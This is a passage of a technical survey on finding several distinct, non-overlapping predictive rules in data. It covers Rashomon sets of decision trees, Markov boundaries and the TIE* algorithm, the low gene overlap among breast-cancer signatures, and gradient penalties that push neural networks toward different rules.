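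Quality on the training data fell as Bach asked for more feature sets or greater differences between them. The largest drop came between the original set and its first alternative. With sets of ten features and τ = 0.1, where two sets may share nine features, quality hardly fell. Data sets with more features tended to lose less quality, presumably because they contained more substitutes.

Predictive performance on test data varied little with the number of alternatives or τ. The search scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with the performance of the resulting trees, so a feature set with a poor score could still predict well. These results suggest that real data often contain several useful feature sets, which is encouraging for the search for disjoint rules.

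However, these averages include only cases where a valid set existed. Three disjoint sets of ten need 30 features, and only 13 of the 30 data sets have that many. The average could even rise with the number of alternatives, because some data sets ran out of alternatives sooner than others. When Bach counted each missing set as having zero quality, the decline in quality was much steeper.

### Listing every near-best decision tree

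The methods so far choose features first and fit a model afterwards. Another approach is to list all the good models in a class and then see which features each one uses. Decision trees are one of the few classes for which this is practical. The usual objective adds a penalty λ for every leaf, the end of a branch where the tree gives its answer:

objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

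The Rashomon set contains every tree, up to a chosen depth, whose objective is within a set tolerance of the best.

This approach can find the two XOR rules that one-at-a-time scores miss. A tree for x₁ XOR x₂ splits on one bit and then the other, giving four leaves. If λ is small and the tolerance is smaller than λ, the Rashomon set on the agreement data contains exactly four trees. Two compute x₁ XOR x₂, one starting with x₁ and one with x₂, and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. A wider tolerance also lets in trees that mix the rules, such as one that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 0 and x₃ XOR x₄ when x₁ = 1. This tree fits every training example but has six leaves and uses all four features.

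Listing the trees takes a lot of computation because even 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete set of good sparse trees on real data. It skips large parts of the search space after proving that they contain no good trees.

The Rashomon set can be huge. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that ten features and a depth of four may give more than 10¹² trees. Their algorithm, SORTD, produces the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after any number of them.

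SORTD does this by keeping a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the two best left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination has an objective of 0.20. Replacing the left subtree gives 0.50 and replacing the right one gives 0.42, so the tree with 0.42 comes next. The algorithm computes further subtrees only when it needs them. It ran up to 100 times as fast as the previous best method.

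*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm, PRAXIS, that is much faster because it does not guarantee a complete list. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds a good tree on each side, and it discards the split if the result is too far from the best objective. This can wrongly exclude some trees, but on every data set where the complete list was available, PRAXIS found more than 98% of it on average. On the Churn data set, which has 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTD took more than 34 hours.

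All of these algorithms require yes-or-no features, so the user must turn a measurement such as blood pressure into questions about a few chosen thresholds. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by using the order of the thresholds. Suppose the best tree with a split at one threshold exceeds the allowed objective by the equivalent of 20 errors. If switching to another threshold moves fewer than 20 cases to the other side of the split, every tree with that split must also exceed the allowed objective, so the algorithm can skip that threshold.

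ArborEnum can also start with few thresholds and add more over time. In tests on eight data sets, most of the features that appeared in any near-best tree showed up early, while the number of trees took longer to settle. A few thresholds may therefore be enough to find most of the usable features. But on some data sets new features kept appearing late in the run, so using only a few thresholds could miss a disjoint rule.

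### Why thousands of trees can contain few disjoint rules

Many trees in a Rashomon set are the same rule written differently, as with the two trees for x₁ XOR x₂. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is. They turned each tree into a logical formula, simplified it, and counted trees with the same simplified formula as one rule. The table gives their average counts for four data sets and the number of original features in each.

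| Data set | Features | Trees | Distinct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 7 | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (whether people accept a coupon) | 25 | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 30 | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Simplifying the formula also removes features that appear in a tree without affecting its output. This matters when searching for disjoint rules, because two trees can split on the same feature even though only one of the underlying rules depends on it.

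Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) showed in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the simplification takes exponential time for some trees. They also found that it can give the wrong answer about whether two trees are equivalent unless it respects two constraints, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that avoids the simplification. The method keeps a list of inputs that distinguish all the rules found so far. If a new tree's predictions on these inputs don't match those of any earlier tree, it is a new rule. If they do match, the algorithm compares the two trees directly. It either proves that they always agree or finds an input on which they differ and adds that input to the list.

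The new method is several orders of magnitude faster. It also recognises equivalences that arise from several thresholds on the same measurement, since a value above 10, for instance, must also be above 5. Such equivalences account for a substantial share of the duplicates in several real Rashomon sets, so the counts of distinct rules in the table may still be too high.

Distinct rules usually share features. For example, moving a threshold from 5 to 6 can create a new rule that depends on the same features. Rules are disjoint if they share no features. Every rule that doesn't always give the same answer depends on at least one feature, so the number of such rules that are mutually disjoint can't exceed the number of features. COMPAS has seven features, so at most seven of the 2,135 distinct near-best rules counted above can be mutually disjoint, or three if each rule needs two features.

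If every near-best model depends on the same feature, no two of them are disjoint. Measuring a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set can reveal such a case. In the credit data studied in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, the range of importance for the feature External Risk Estimate stayed above zero even after the analysis included other features. A model that ignored this feature would give it an importance of zero, so every near-best model in that set must use it.

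There may be no two disjoint rules even when no single feature is essential. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent random bits, let x₃ = x₁ XOR x₂, and let the label be 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Any two of the three features determine the label, so no feature is essential. But no single feature determines it, so every perfect rule uses at least two of the three features, and any two such rules share a feature.

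## Do non-overlapping feature sets mean different explanations?

Two rules can share no features and still respond to the same thing. If a table lists each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a rule that uses one column and a rule that uses the other give the same explanation. Two feature sets can also seem equally good only because the sample is too small to show which is better. So when a search returns several sets, we still have to check whether they carry the same information about the label and whether they get it from the same source.

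### When a label has several Markov boundaries

Let F be the set of all features and T the label. A set M of features is a Markov blanket of T if the other features tell us nothing more about T once we know M:

T ⊥ (F \ M) | M

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and F \ M contains the features outside M. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that contains no smaller one. Statnikov and Aliferis proved in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010) that the Markov boundaries are exactly the feature sets that predict the label as well as possible and contain no redundant features.

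A label has only one boundary if the data satisfy the intersection property. For any non-overlapping feature sets A, B and C, this property states:

if T ⊥ A | (B ∪ C) and T ⊥ B | (A ∪ C), then T ⊥ (A ∪ B) | C

In words, if A adds nothing to B and C, and B adds nothing to A and C, then A and B together add nothing to C. The property always holds when every combination of feature values and labels has a positive probability.

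If the intersection property holds, there is only one Markov boundary. Suppose there were two, M₁ and M₂. Let C be the features they share, A the features only in M₁, and B the features only in M₂. Because M₁ and M₂ are both blankets, B adds no information about the label once M₁ is known, and A adds none once M₂ is known. By the intersection property, A and B together add nothing to C, so C is already a blanket. A boundary can't contain a smaller blanket, so M₁ and M₂ must both equal C. If they were disjoint, C would be empty and no feature would carry any information about the label. Disjoint boundaries therefore exist only where the intersection property fails.

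A label can have more than one Markov boundary when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose X predicts the label and X′ is a copy of X. Once either feature is known, the other adds no information about the label, even though the two together are informative. If no other feature matters, {X} and {X′} are both Markov boundaries. The positivity condition doesn't hold because X and X′ never take different values.

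Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, point out that copies also cause a problem for an older way of classifying features, which calls a feature strongly relevant if it provides information that all the others together lack. If every feature in a boundary has a copy, no feature is strongly relevant, even though accurate prediction needs one from each pair. They call such features replaceable, and call a feature indispensable only if it belongs to every boundary.

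Data from an agreement region can have several boundaries for the same reason. In the axis-aligned example, no training point has a positive x and a negative y. Both {x} and {y} are boundaries there, even though y is not a copy of x.

Statnikov and Aliferis give an example with three genes in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both boundaries, although neither A nor B determines the other. This can happen if A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the disease depends on A only through whether A is 2. If B is 2 exactly when A is 2, and is otherwise 0 or 1 at random, then B contains all the information that A has about the disease. In their example, A is a cause of the disease and B is not, so a researcher who saw only {B, C} would miss the causal role of A.

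### How TIE* searches for every boundary

Statnikov and Aliferis designed an algorithm called TIE* to find all the Markov boundaries of a label. It relies on an existing algorithm that finds one boundary at a time, and works as follows:

1. Find one boundary, M, using all the features.
2. Withhold some of the features in the boundaries found so far, and search the remaining features.
3. Keep the new set if it predicts the label as well as M does, and discard it otherwise.
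4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no more sets of features to withhold.

In the three-gene example, suppose the first search returns {A, C}. Withholding A gives {B, C}, which predicts equally well, so TIE* keeps it. Withholding C leaves only A and B, which predict less well, so TIE* discards the result. It can then skip every larger withheld set that includes C, since removing more features can't restore the lost information. Withholding both A and B leaves only C, which also predicts less well, and the search ends with two boundaries.

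Step 3 is necessary because a search of the reduced data returns the best set it can find, even if that set is poor. Lasso enumeration also excludes selected features and searches again, but it lists solutions in order of fit instead of testing whether they are equivalent.

With enough data, TIE* finds every boundary if the algorithm it relies on finds a boundary in each reduced data set. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time may fail to find one. It works if features that are uninformative separately are also uninformative together, but XOR violates that condition.

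There may also be too many boundaries to list. If a boundary has 20 features and each has an exact copy, there are 2²⁰ boundaries, or about a million. But at most two can be mutually disjoint, because each must use one feature from every pair.

Statnikov and Aliferis tested TIE\* on simulated data with 72 known boundaries, and it found all of them, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000. According to Lytkin, McVoy and colleagues (2011), in *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures*, every boundary contains the same gene, plus one gene from each of four groups with four, two, three and three members, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72. No two boundaries are therefore disjoint. The select-and-delete procedure found only one of the 72 because it deleted the shared gene after the first round.

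Statnikov and Aliferis next compared TIE* with eight competing methods on six pairs of data sets on gene activity in human cancers. They searched for gene sets in one member of each pair and tested them on the other, which came from a different laboratory or measuring platform. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. TIE* matched the best average score in five of the six pairs and fell short by less than 0.009 in the other. No competing method matched the best score in more than two. The sets that TIE* found in each data set had many genes in common, so most were variants of one another.

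In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) compared the TIE* family with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from a range of fields. They concluded that the family was efficient and broadly applicable, and that data with several Markov boundaries are common in practice.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found fewer equivalent feature sets in 11 data sets with between about 2,000 and 60,000 cases. They designed strict tests to avoid false equivalences. Seven data sets had only one solution, and the other four each had at most 19 additional solutions.

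### Equal accuracy and equal information

Step 3 of TIE* needs a definition of when two feature sets predict equally well. The weakest definition is that the best models on the two sets have the same average loss. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos show that two sets can meet this definition and still carry different information about the target. For example, let X and Y be independent normal variables with the same variance, and let the target be X + Y. X and Y predict the target equally well, but each supplies a different term of the sum, so the only Markov boundary is {X, Y}.

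The same example works for classification. If the label is 1 whenever X + Y is positive, a rule that uses only the sign of X is right 75% of the time, and so is a rule that uses only the sign of Y. But the two rules agree on only half of all cases.

Information equivalence is stricter. Two sets A and B are information equivalent if each adds nothing once we know the other:

T ⊥ A | B and T ⊥ B | A

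Any two Markov boundaries meet this condition. Each also gives the same probability for the label as all the features together, so the best possible classifiers on the two sets make the same prediction for every case. If two classifiers often disagree, either their feature sets are not both Markov boundaries or at least one classifier makes poor use of its features.

To test information equivalence, Borboudakis and Tsamardinos fit a model on both sets together and check whether it improves on the model for each set alone. When the sample is small, finding no improvement is weak evidence of equivalence, because the test may miss a real one. They therefore recommend first comparing the two models' losses or predictions, which takes less data, and discarding pairs that clearly differ.

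### Breast-cancer signatures with few genes in common

A gene signature is a set of genes and a rule that uses their activity to predict something about a patient. Many breast cancer signatures predict whether the disease will return or spread, but they share few genes. *Integration of breast cancer gene signatures based on graph centrality* reports that, across 94 signatures, 58.6% of the genes appeared in only one.

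Differences in patients, equipment or statistical methods between studies might have caused the mismatch, but Ein-Dor and colleagues showed in 2005 that these differences could not fully explain it. According to *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh, 2008), Ein-Dor's group repeated the same analysis within a single data set and found many gene lists that predicted the outcome equally well. Any two of these lists shared only a few genes.

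The signatures also perform similarly in much larger samples. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues, 2008) combined published data on 2,833 tumours and found that nine signatures predicted outcomes about equally well.

### Many genes, one process

The signatures may measure the same biological process through different genes. Wirapati and colleagues chose one gene each to represent cell proliferation, oestrogen-receptor signalling and HER2 signalling in breast cancer, then looked for other genes whose activity closely followed each one. Of 524 genes significantly associated with survival, 71% strongly followed the proliferation gene, 26% the oestrogen-receptor gene and 2.2% the HER2 gene.

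They also split each signature into its proliferation genes and the rest. The proliferation genes alone generally predicted as well as the full signature, and sometimes better, while the remaining genes typically did worse. This is stronger evidence than the 71% figure because it tests which genes in each signature account for its predictive power.

Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008) reached a similar result with a different method in *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures*. Among seven signatures, no probe set (a group of probes that measures one gene) appeared in more than four. The team then added to each signature every probe set that correlated strongly with one of its genes. After this, 72 probe sets appeared in at least five signatures, and they were rich in genes for copying DNA and dividing cells.

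Shen and colleagues compared signatures by concept modules, which are published gene sets, such as the genes that respond to a particular drug or mutation. A 70-gene signature and a 512-gene signature based on wound healing had only two genes in common but shared 142 of the 661 modules tested. A module counted if its p-value was below 0.3. At that loose threshold, two unrelated signatures could share about 60 modules by chance (661 × 0.3 × 0.3), well below the 142 observed.

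The main theme in their analysis was oestrogen signalling, not proliferation. Wirapati and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. Most tumours without oestrogen receptors have high proliferation, and the Wirapati data suggest that this is the main reason receptor status predicts survival.

But proliferation may not be the only useful process. Reyal and colleagues built separate classifiers from 11 groups of genes with related functions, and 10 of the classifiers were significantly associated with the spread of cancer. They then combined the classifiers in pairs and chose the best pair, which used immune genes and RNA-splicing genes. In a separate set of 295 patients, the hazard of metastasis was about four times as high for patients whom both classifiers placed in the poor-outcome group as for those whom both placed in the good-outcome group. These two groups of genes are better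 candidates for different explanations than two lists of proliferation genes.

### Small samples and unstable selection

The other explanation is that small studies can't reliably identify the best genes. The 70-gene signature came from 78 tumours and about 25,000 genes. Suppose two genes have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the outcome. With 78 patients, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the weaker gene ranks higher about 37% of the time. With 2,000 patients, that falls to about 4%. A study that ranks thousands of genes and keeps the top 70 makes many such mistakes.

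According to Shen and colleagues, Ein-Dor and colleagues later estimated that studies would need several thousand patients for two gene lists to share half their genes. *Can Survival Prediction Be Improved By Merging Gene Expression Data Sets?* found little or no overlap between the 100 top-ranked genes from different data sets. Even ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor and a well-known predictor of survival, did not appear on every list.

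A shared process makes selection less stable because many genes predict the outcome almost equally well. Suppose the outcome depends on proliferation, and each gene measures proliferation plus independent noise whose variance is a quarter of that of proliferation. The average of ten such genes captures about 97.6% of the variation in proliferation, and the average of a second, non-overlapping set of ten captures exactly as much. Chance differences between patients then determine which set a study selects.

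But neither set of ten is a Markov boundary. Together they capture about 98.8%, so each adds a little to the other. With unlimited data, the only boundary would contain every gene that measures proliferation. In a small study, this improvement would be too slight to detect, so the sets would wrongly appear equivalent.

Increasing the sample size is the most direct way to distinguish true equivalence from sampling instability. Statnikov and Aliferis ran TIE* on samples of 300 to 30,000 simulated patients whose data closely resembled real gene measurements. The number of equally predictive gene sets fell at first and then levelled off, staying between 160 and 644 for samples of at least 4,500. Excluding sets that contained a smaller set from the same run left between 53 and 279.

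These results suggest that small samples cause some, but not all, of the apparent equivalences. This conclusion depends on how closely the simulation matches real biology, and very small differences may go undetected even with 30,000 patients.

Lytkin and colleagues used a much smaller data set of 112 blood samples to distinguish people with symptoms of a respiratory virus from uninfected people. TIE* returned 3,473 signatures that predicted well on independent data, with an average AUC of 0.92, but 112 samples are too few to show that they all carry the same information. The signatures contained 11 genes on average and drew on only 57 genes in total, so only about five signatures of that size could be disjoint from one another.

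Even when feature sets remain equivalent in large samples, the cause may not be biological. Statnikov and Aliferis list nine possible causes of multiple signatures, several of which arise from measurement. For example, some microarrays measure the same gene with more than one probe, and some ways of standardising the data increase the correlations between genes.

### Different decisions about the same patient

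Signatures with similar overall accuracy can put the same patient in different risk groups. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* (Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues, 2008) applied the 70-gene signature, a 76-gene signature and a 97-gene index based on tumour grade to 198 untreated patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. All three agreed on the risk group for 135 patients (68%). The table compares their agreement with what we would expect if each signature assigned the same number of patients to each group as it did in the study, but independently of the other signatures.

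| Signatures compared | Observed agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70-gene and 76-gene | 71% | 57% |
| 76-gene and grade index | 76% | 57% |
| 70-gene and grade index | 88% | 55% |
| All three | 68% | 35% |

The differences in predictive performance were not statistically significant, but with 198 patients, the estimates were too uncertain to show that the signatures perform equally well. The high-risk group had an estimated 7.1 times the hazard of the low-risk group with the 70-gene signature, but 3.2 times with the 76-gene signature. Combining all three signatures brought no significant improvement. This is consistent with the signatures carrying much the same information, but it is weak evidence in a sample of this size.

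Reyal and colleagues tested nine classifiers with similar overall performance. All nine agreed on 322 of 724 patients (44%) when the outcome was metastasis, and on 49% of 403 patients when it was death from breast cancer. Even if each classifier independently departed from a common answer in only 8% of cases, all nine would agree just 47% of the time. But for about 16% of the patients in the metastasis group, more than a third of the classifiers disagreed with the rest, so not all the conflicts came from one classifier disagreeing with the other eight.

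Two classifiers can disagree about a patient even if they measure the same process. Wirapati and colleagues found no natural gap between tumours with high and low proliferation, so any cut-off will fall among patients with similar scores. Two noisy measures of proliferation can put the same patient on different sides of the cut-off. If the measures have a correlation of 0.8 and each splits the patients at the median, they agree on about 80% of patients.

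Noise alone may not explain the 71% agreement between the 70-gene and 76-gene signatures. In the simple model above, two separate averages of ten genes would agree on about 93% of patients, and longer lists would agree even more often. Different platforms are probably not the main reason for the lower agreement. The 70-gene signature and the grade index used different platforms and agreed on 88% of patients, while the 76-gene signature and the grade index used the same platform and agreed on 76%. The 76-gene signature may therefore partly measure something other than proliferation, or measure proliferation less well.

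### What disjointness establishes

Disjoint rules have practical uses. A laboratory that can't measure one set of genes can use the other, and an error in measuring one gene affects only one rule.

In a patient, however, genes don't change one at a time. A drug that slows cell division could alter many genes in both signatures and change both predictions. We can test whether two feature sets reflect different processes by checking whether each still predicts outcomes among patients with the same level of proliferation. Two sets that predict only by measuring proliferation would fail this test, even if they had no genes in common.

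Disjointness also doesn't show which features are causes. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* (2026) addresses this by using TIE* to extract all the Markov boundaries it can find. It then estimates each variable's causal effect with every boundary in turn and reports the range. These estimates still rely on assumptions about unmeasured causes.

A substitute also doesn't change which features a particular classifier uses. A gene signature that would predict just as well without its non-proliferation genes can still depend on them, so changing one of them could move a patient from low risk to high risk.

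## How can a network be trained to find the other rules?

Select-and-delete removes features from the data and fits a new model to the rest. A neural network can instead keep every feature and be trained with an extra loss term that penalizes responding to some of them. The penalty can differ between examples, which helps with photographs, where a misleading object may appear in a different place each time. This approach needs a measure of how strongly the network responds to each feature of each example.

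### Input gradients

Training already computes how the loss changes with each weight. The same calculation also gives the gradient of the output f with respect to the D features, known as the input gradient:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_D)

If a component of the gradient is large, a small change in the corresponding feature changes the output a lot. For example, the gradient of 3x + y is (3, 1) everywhere. At the decision boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary.

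An input gradient describes one trained model, not the other rules that might fit the data. It is also local, so a network can have a zero gradient for some feature at every training example and still depend on that feature elsewhere.

### Penalising the first explanation

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on chosen components of the input gradient. They record the choice in a mask A, where Aₙd is 1 if the network should avoid using feature d on example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

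L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards correct predictions. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. The second term penalises the masked gradient components, and the third is an L2 penalty on the weights θ.

With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and s = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The derivative in the second term is then (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x. It is zero when p = 1/2, so the penalty acts mainly on examples that the network classifies with confidence.

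An expert who knows which features are misleading can fill in the mask by hand. When nobody knows, the find-another-explanation method builds the mask from the networks themselves:

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. For each training example, mark every gradient component whose size is at least a fraction c of the largest one.
3. Add these marks to the mask and train another network.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

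With c = 0.67 and a gradient of (0.9, −0.7, 0.1), the first two features are marked, because 0.7/0.9 is about 0.78, which is above the cutoff. In practice, this cutoff usually marked 2–5% of the components.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty strength λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. Validation accuracy is a poor guide to λ₁, because validation examples usually contain the same misleading patterns as the training examples.

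### A corner rule and a top-row rule

The first test of the method used images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. The two rules share no pixels, and either one classifies every image correctly.

Ordinary training found the corner rule every time, probably because the corners can match in only four ways, while three pixels can have different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. When the team masked the corners by hand, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included them. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network learned a hybrid of the two rules.

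Find-another-explanation switched from one rule to the other without a hand-made mask. The first network used the corners, and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as we'd expect if no other rule was available. However, the team had raised λ₁ to a million for that round, and a penalty that strong can ruin accuracy by itself. The gradients had also stopped changing in any meaningful way, which is better evidence that no other rule was available than the low accuracy.

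### Flowers, tumours and digits

The team also built a data set of 100 rows, each combining four measurements of a flower with 30 measurements of a tumour. Either group of features could predict the label. An ordinary network reached 92% test accuracy, which fell to 81% when the team removed the flower features from the test data. Networks trained in later rounds of find-another-explanation relied less on the flower features. They were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on the test data without flower features.

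In another test, each image of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. One round of masking raised test accuracy to about 96%, the accuracy of a network trained on normal digits. By the last round, though, some of the network's responses had shifted back to the squares.

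Results on text were less clear. The networks classified posts from newsgroups about atheism and Christianity, and the most influential words changed from round to round. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

In the flower and digit experiments, the team knew which features were misleading and could build a test set that exposed them. With ordinary data, the method would return the same sequence of networks but would not indicate which one to keep.

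### When the first network uses everything

Ross and colleagues report in their 2018 paper on diverse rules that find-another-explanation fails on the axis-aligned data, the simplest case for feature selection. Ordinary training finds a mixture such as x + y > 0, whose gradient has two equal components at every example. The mask then covers both features, leaving no feature that the next network can use freely. Its accuracy falls, and the search ends with only the mixed rule.

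An uneven mixture causes a different problem. If the first network computes 2x + y > 0, the component for y is half as large as the one for x and falls below the cutoff, so the mask covers only x. The second network can then learn y > 0. A third round would mask both features, so the search returns the mixture and y > 0, but never x > 0.

The method worked on the coloured images because the network learned only the easier rule in ordinary training. It therefore suits rules that differ greatly in difficulty, which simplicity bias keeps separate. When the rules are about equally easy, the network learns a mixture of them in the first round, and later masking cannot separate them.

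### Small changes and right angles

To avoid this problem, Ross and colleagues train all the networks together and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in the input. They aim for local independence, and a short calculation shows how the penalty promotes it.

Let δ be a small random change to the input, whose components are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². For small changes, both rules are almost linear:

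f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ and g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ ∇g(x) · δ

The average of δᵢδⱼ is σ² when i = j and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two output changes is therefore

E[(∇f · δ)(∇g · δ)] = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂g/∂xⱼ) E[δᵢδⱼ] = σ² ∇f · ∇g

Their variances are σ²|∇f|² and σ²|∇g|². Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations cancels σ² and leaves

correlation = ∇f · ∇g / (|∇f| |∇g|) = cos(∇f, ∇g)

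The correlation between the two changes is thus cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Zero correlation implies independence here, though not in general, because both changes are weighted sums of the same normal variables. Their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − cos² θ). This is zero for gradients at right angles and about 0.14 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as they line up.

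The training loss uses the squared cosine:

average over x of [Σₘ loss(fₘ, x) + λ Σ cos²(∇fₐ(x), ∇f_b(x))]

The second sum runs over every pair of networks. A function and its negative depend on the same features, so a cosine of −1 is as bad as a cosine of 1, and squaring treats them the same. The team set λ to 0.1 and used the gradients of the log-odds. These point along the same line as the gradients of the probability, but they don't become too small to compute accurately when a network is confident.

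### Right angles without disjoint features

Disjoint rules always satisfy this condition, because each feature's component is zero in at least one of the two gradients. The quadratic pair, 2xy and x² − y², also satisfies it except at the origin, where both gradients are zero and the angle between them is undefined.

The rotated pair has gradients (½, √3/2) and (−√3/2, ½), and their dot product is

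½ · (−√3/2) + (√3/2) · ½ = −√3/4 + √3/4 = 0

Each function in these two pairs depends on both x and y, so the penalty allows rules that feature selection can't isolate.

However, whether two gradients are perpendicular can depend on the units of measurement. The gradients of x + y and x − y are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we record x in units ten times smaller, the gradients become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine is about −0.98. The gradients of disjoint rules stay perpendicular whatever units each feature uses, because their zero components stay zero. In their follow-up on ensembles, Ross and colleagues advise putting features on a common scale before training.

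The training data also have to rule out most alternative rules. In the axis-aligned case, the training points fill two opposite quadrants, so the lines x = 0 and y = 0 are the only perpendicular pair through the origin that fits. If the points filled only the middle 60 degrees of each quadrant, we could turn the pair by up to 15 degrees either way and still classify every example correctly. The penalty would not favor the original rules over the rotated ones.

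### Recovering known rules

On the three two-dimensional data sets, Ross and colleagues trained two networks together, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. With the penalty, the networks approximated the original functions, including the rotated and quadratic pairs. A normally trained network blended the two functions each time.

When four networks were trained at once on the eight-feature data, each closely matched a different one of the four rules that ordinary training had blended. The networks' predictions were independent over the whole input space.

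These tests favoured the method because the team knew how many rules to look for and every rule fitted the data perfectly. The loss requires the number of networks to be set in advance. At any point in a space with D dimensions, at most D non-zero gradients can be mutually perpendicular, so data with D features can have at most D locally independent rules. The eight-feature data could have had up to eight such rules, but the team built in only four.

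We can get a tighter estimate by adding networks until one fails to fit the training data. The team found that when they trained too many networks, some fitted the data poorly instead of copying the gradients of others. But a poor fit is only indirect evidence that no more rules exist, since a network can also fail on a rule that is hard to learn.

### Predictions far from the training data

Ross and colleagues later tested the penalty on five standard data sets. They combined the predictions of each group of networks, known as an ensemble, and compared the results with those from five other ways of building ensembles. The simplest was random restarts, which trains the same network several times from different starting weights.

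They split the data in two ways. The random split used 80% of the examples for training and validation and the rest for testing. The extrapolation split used the half of the examples closest to the origin for training and the half farthest away for testing. The table gives the average AUC for each method.

| Data set | Random split: restarts | Random split: gradient penalty | Extrapolation: restarts | Extrapolation: best of the other four | Extrapolation: gradient penalty |
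|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The penalty clearly helped on Mushroom and Ionosphere when the test examples lay far from the training data. It made little difference on the other three data sets. Random restarts produced almost the same function each time, with an average squared cosine between 0.8 and 1.0. With the penalty, the average fell to about zero on every extrapolation split.

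For the extrapolation results, the team chose the penalty strength and the number of networks using validation examples that were also far from the origin. Real applications may lack such examples, and someone with only nearby ones might choose worse settings. The comparison between methods is still fair because every method had this advantage.

These scores also don't show how many rules the data contain. In another test, on a small set of intensive-care records, two strongly separated networks improved predictions about as much as 13 weakly separated ones.

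The method took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts, because training has to differentiate the gradients again. It worked well with ReLU and softplus units, whose outputs keep growing for large inputs, but behaved inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh units, whose outputs level off.

### Images with four rules

Nobody knows the true rules in the benchmark data, so later researchers built images that contain known rules. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) used collages that each combine pictures of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training collages, each picture predicts the label. In each of the four test sets, one picture still predicts the label and the other three are randomised.

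Thirty-two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights all used only the handwritten digit. With an added penalty on the dot product of the input gradients, not divided by the gradients' lengths, the best of 32 networks for each test scored 95.6% on digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 61.1% on vehicles. Networks of the same design trained with only one informative picture scored 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. Together, the networks trained with the penalty therefore recovered some of the information in all four pictures.

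Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) later tested the squared cosine on similar collages in *Predicting is not Understanding*, and it did much worse. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tests, again using the best network for each. A network that reads the digit perfectly and guesses on the other three tests averages 62.5%.

| Training method | Networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
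| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2% |
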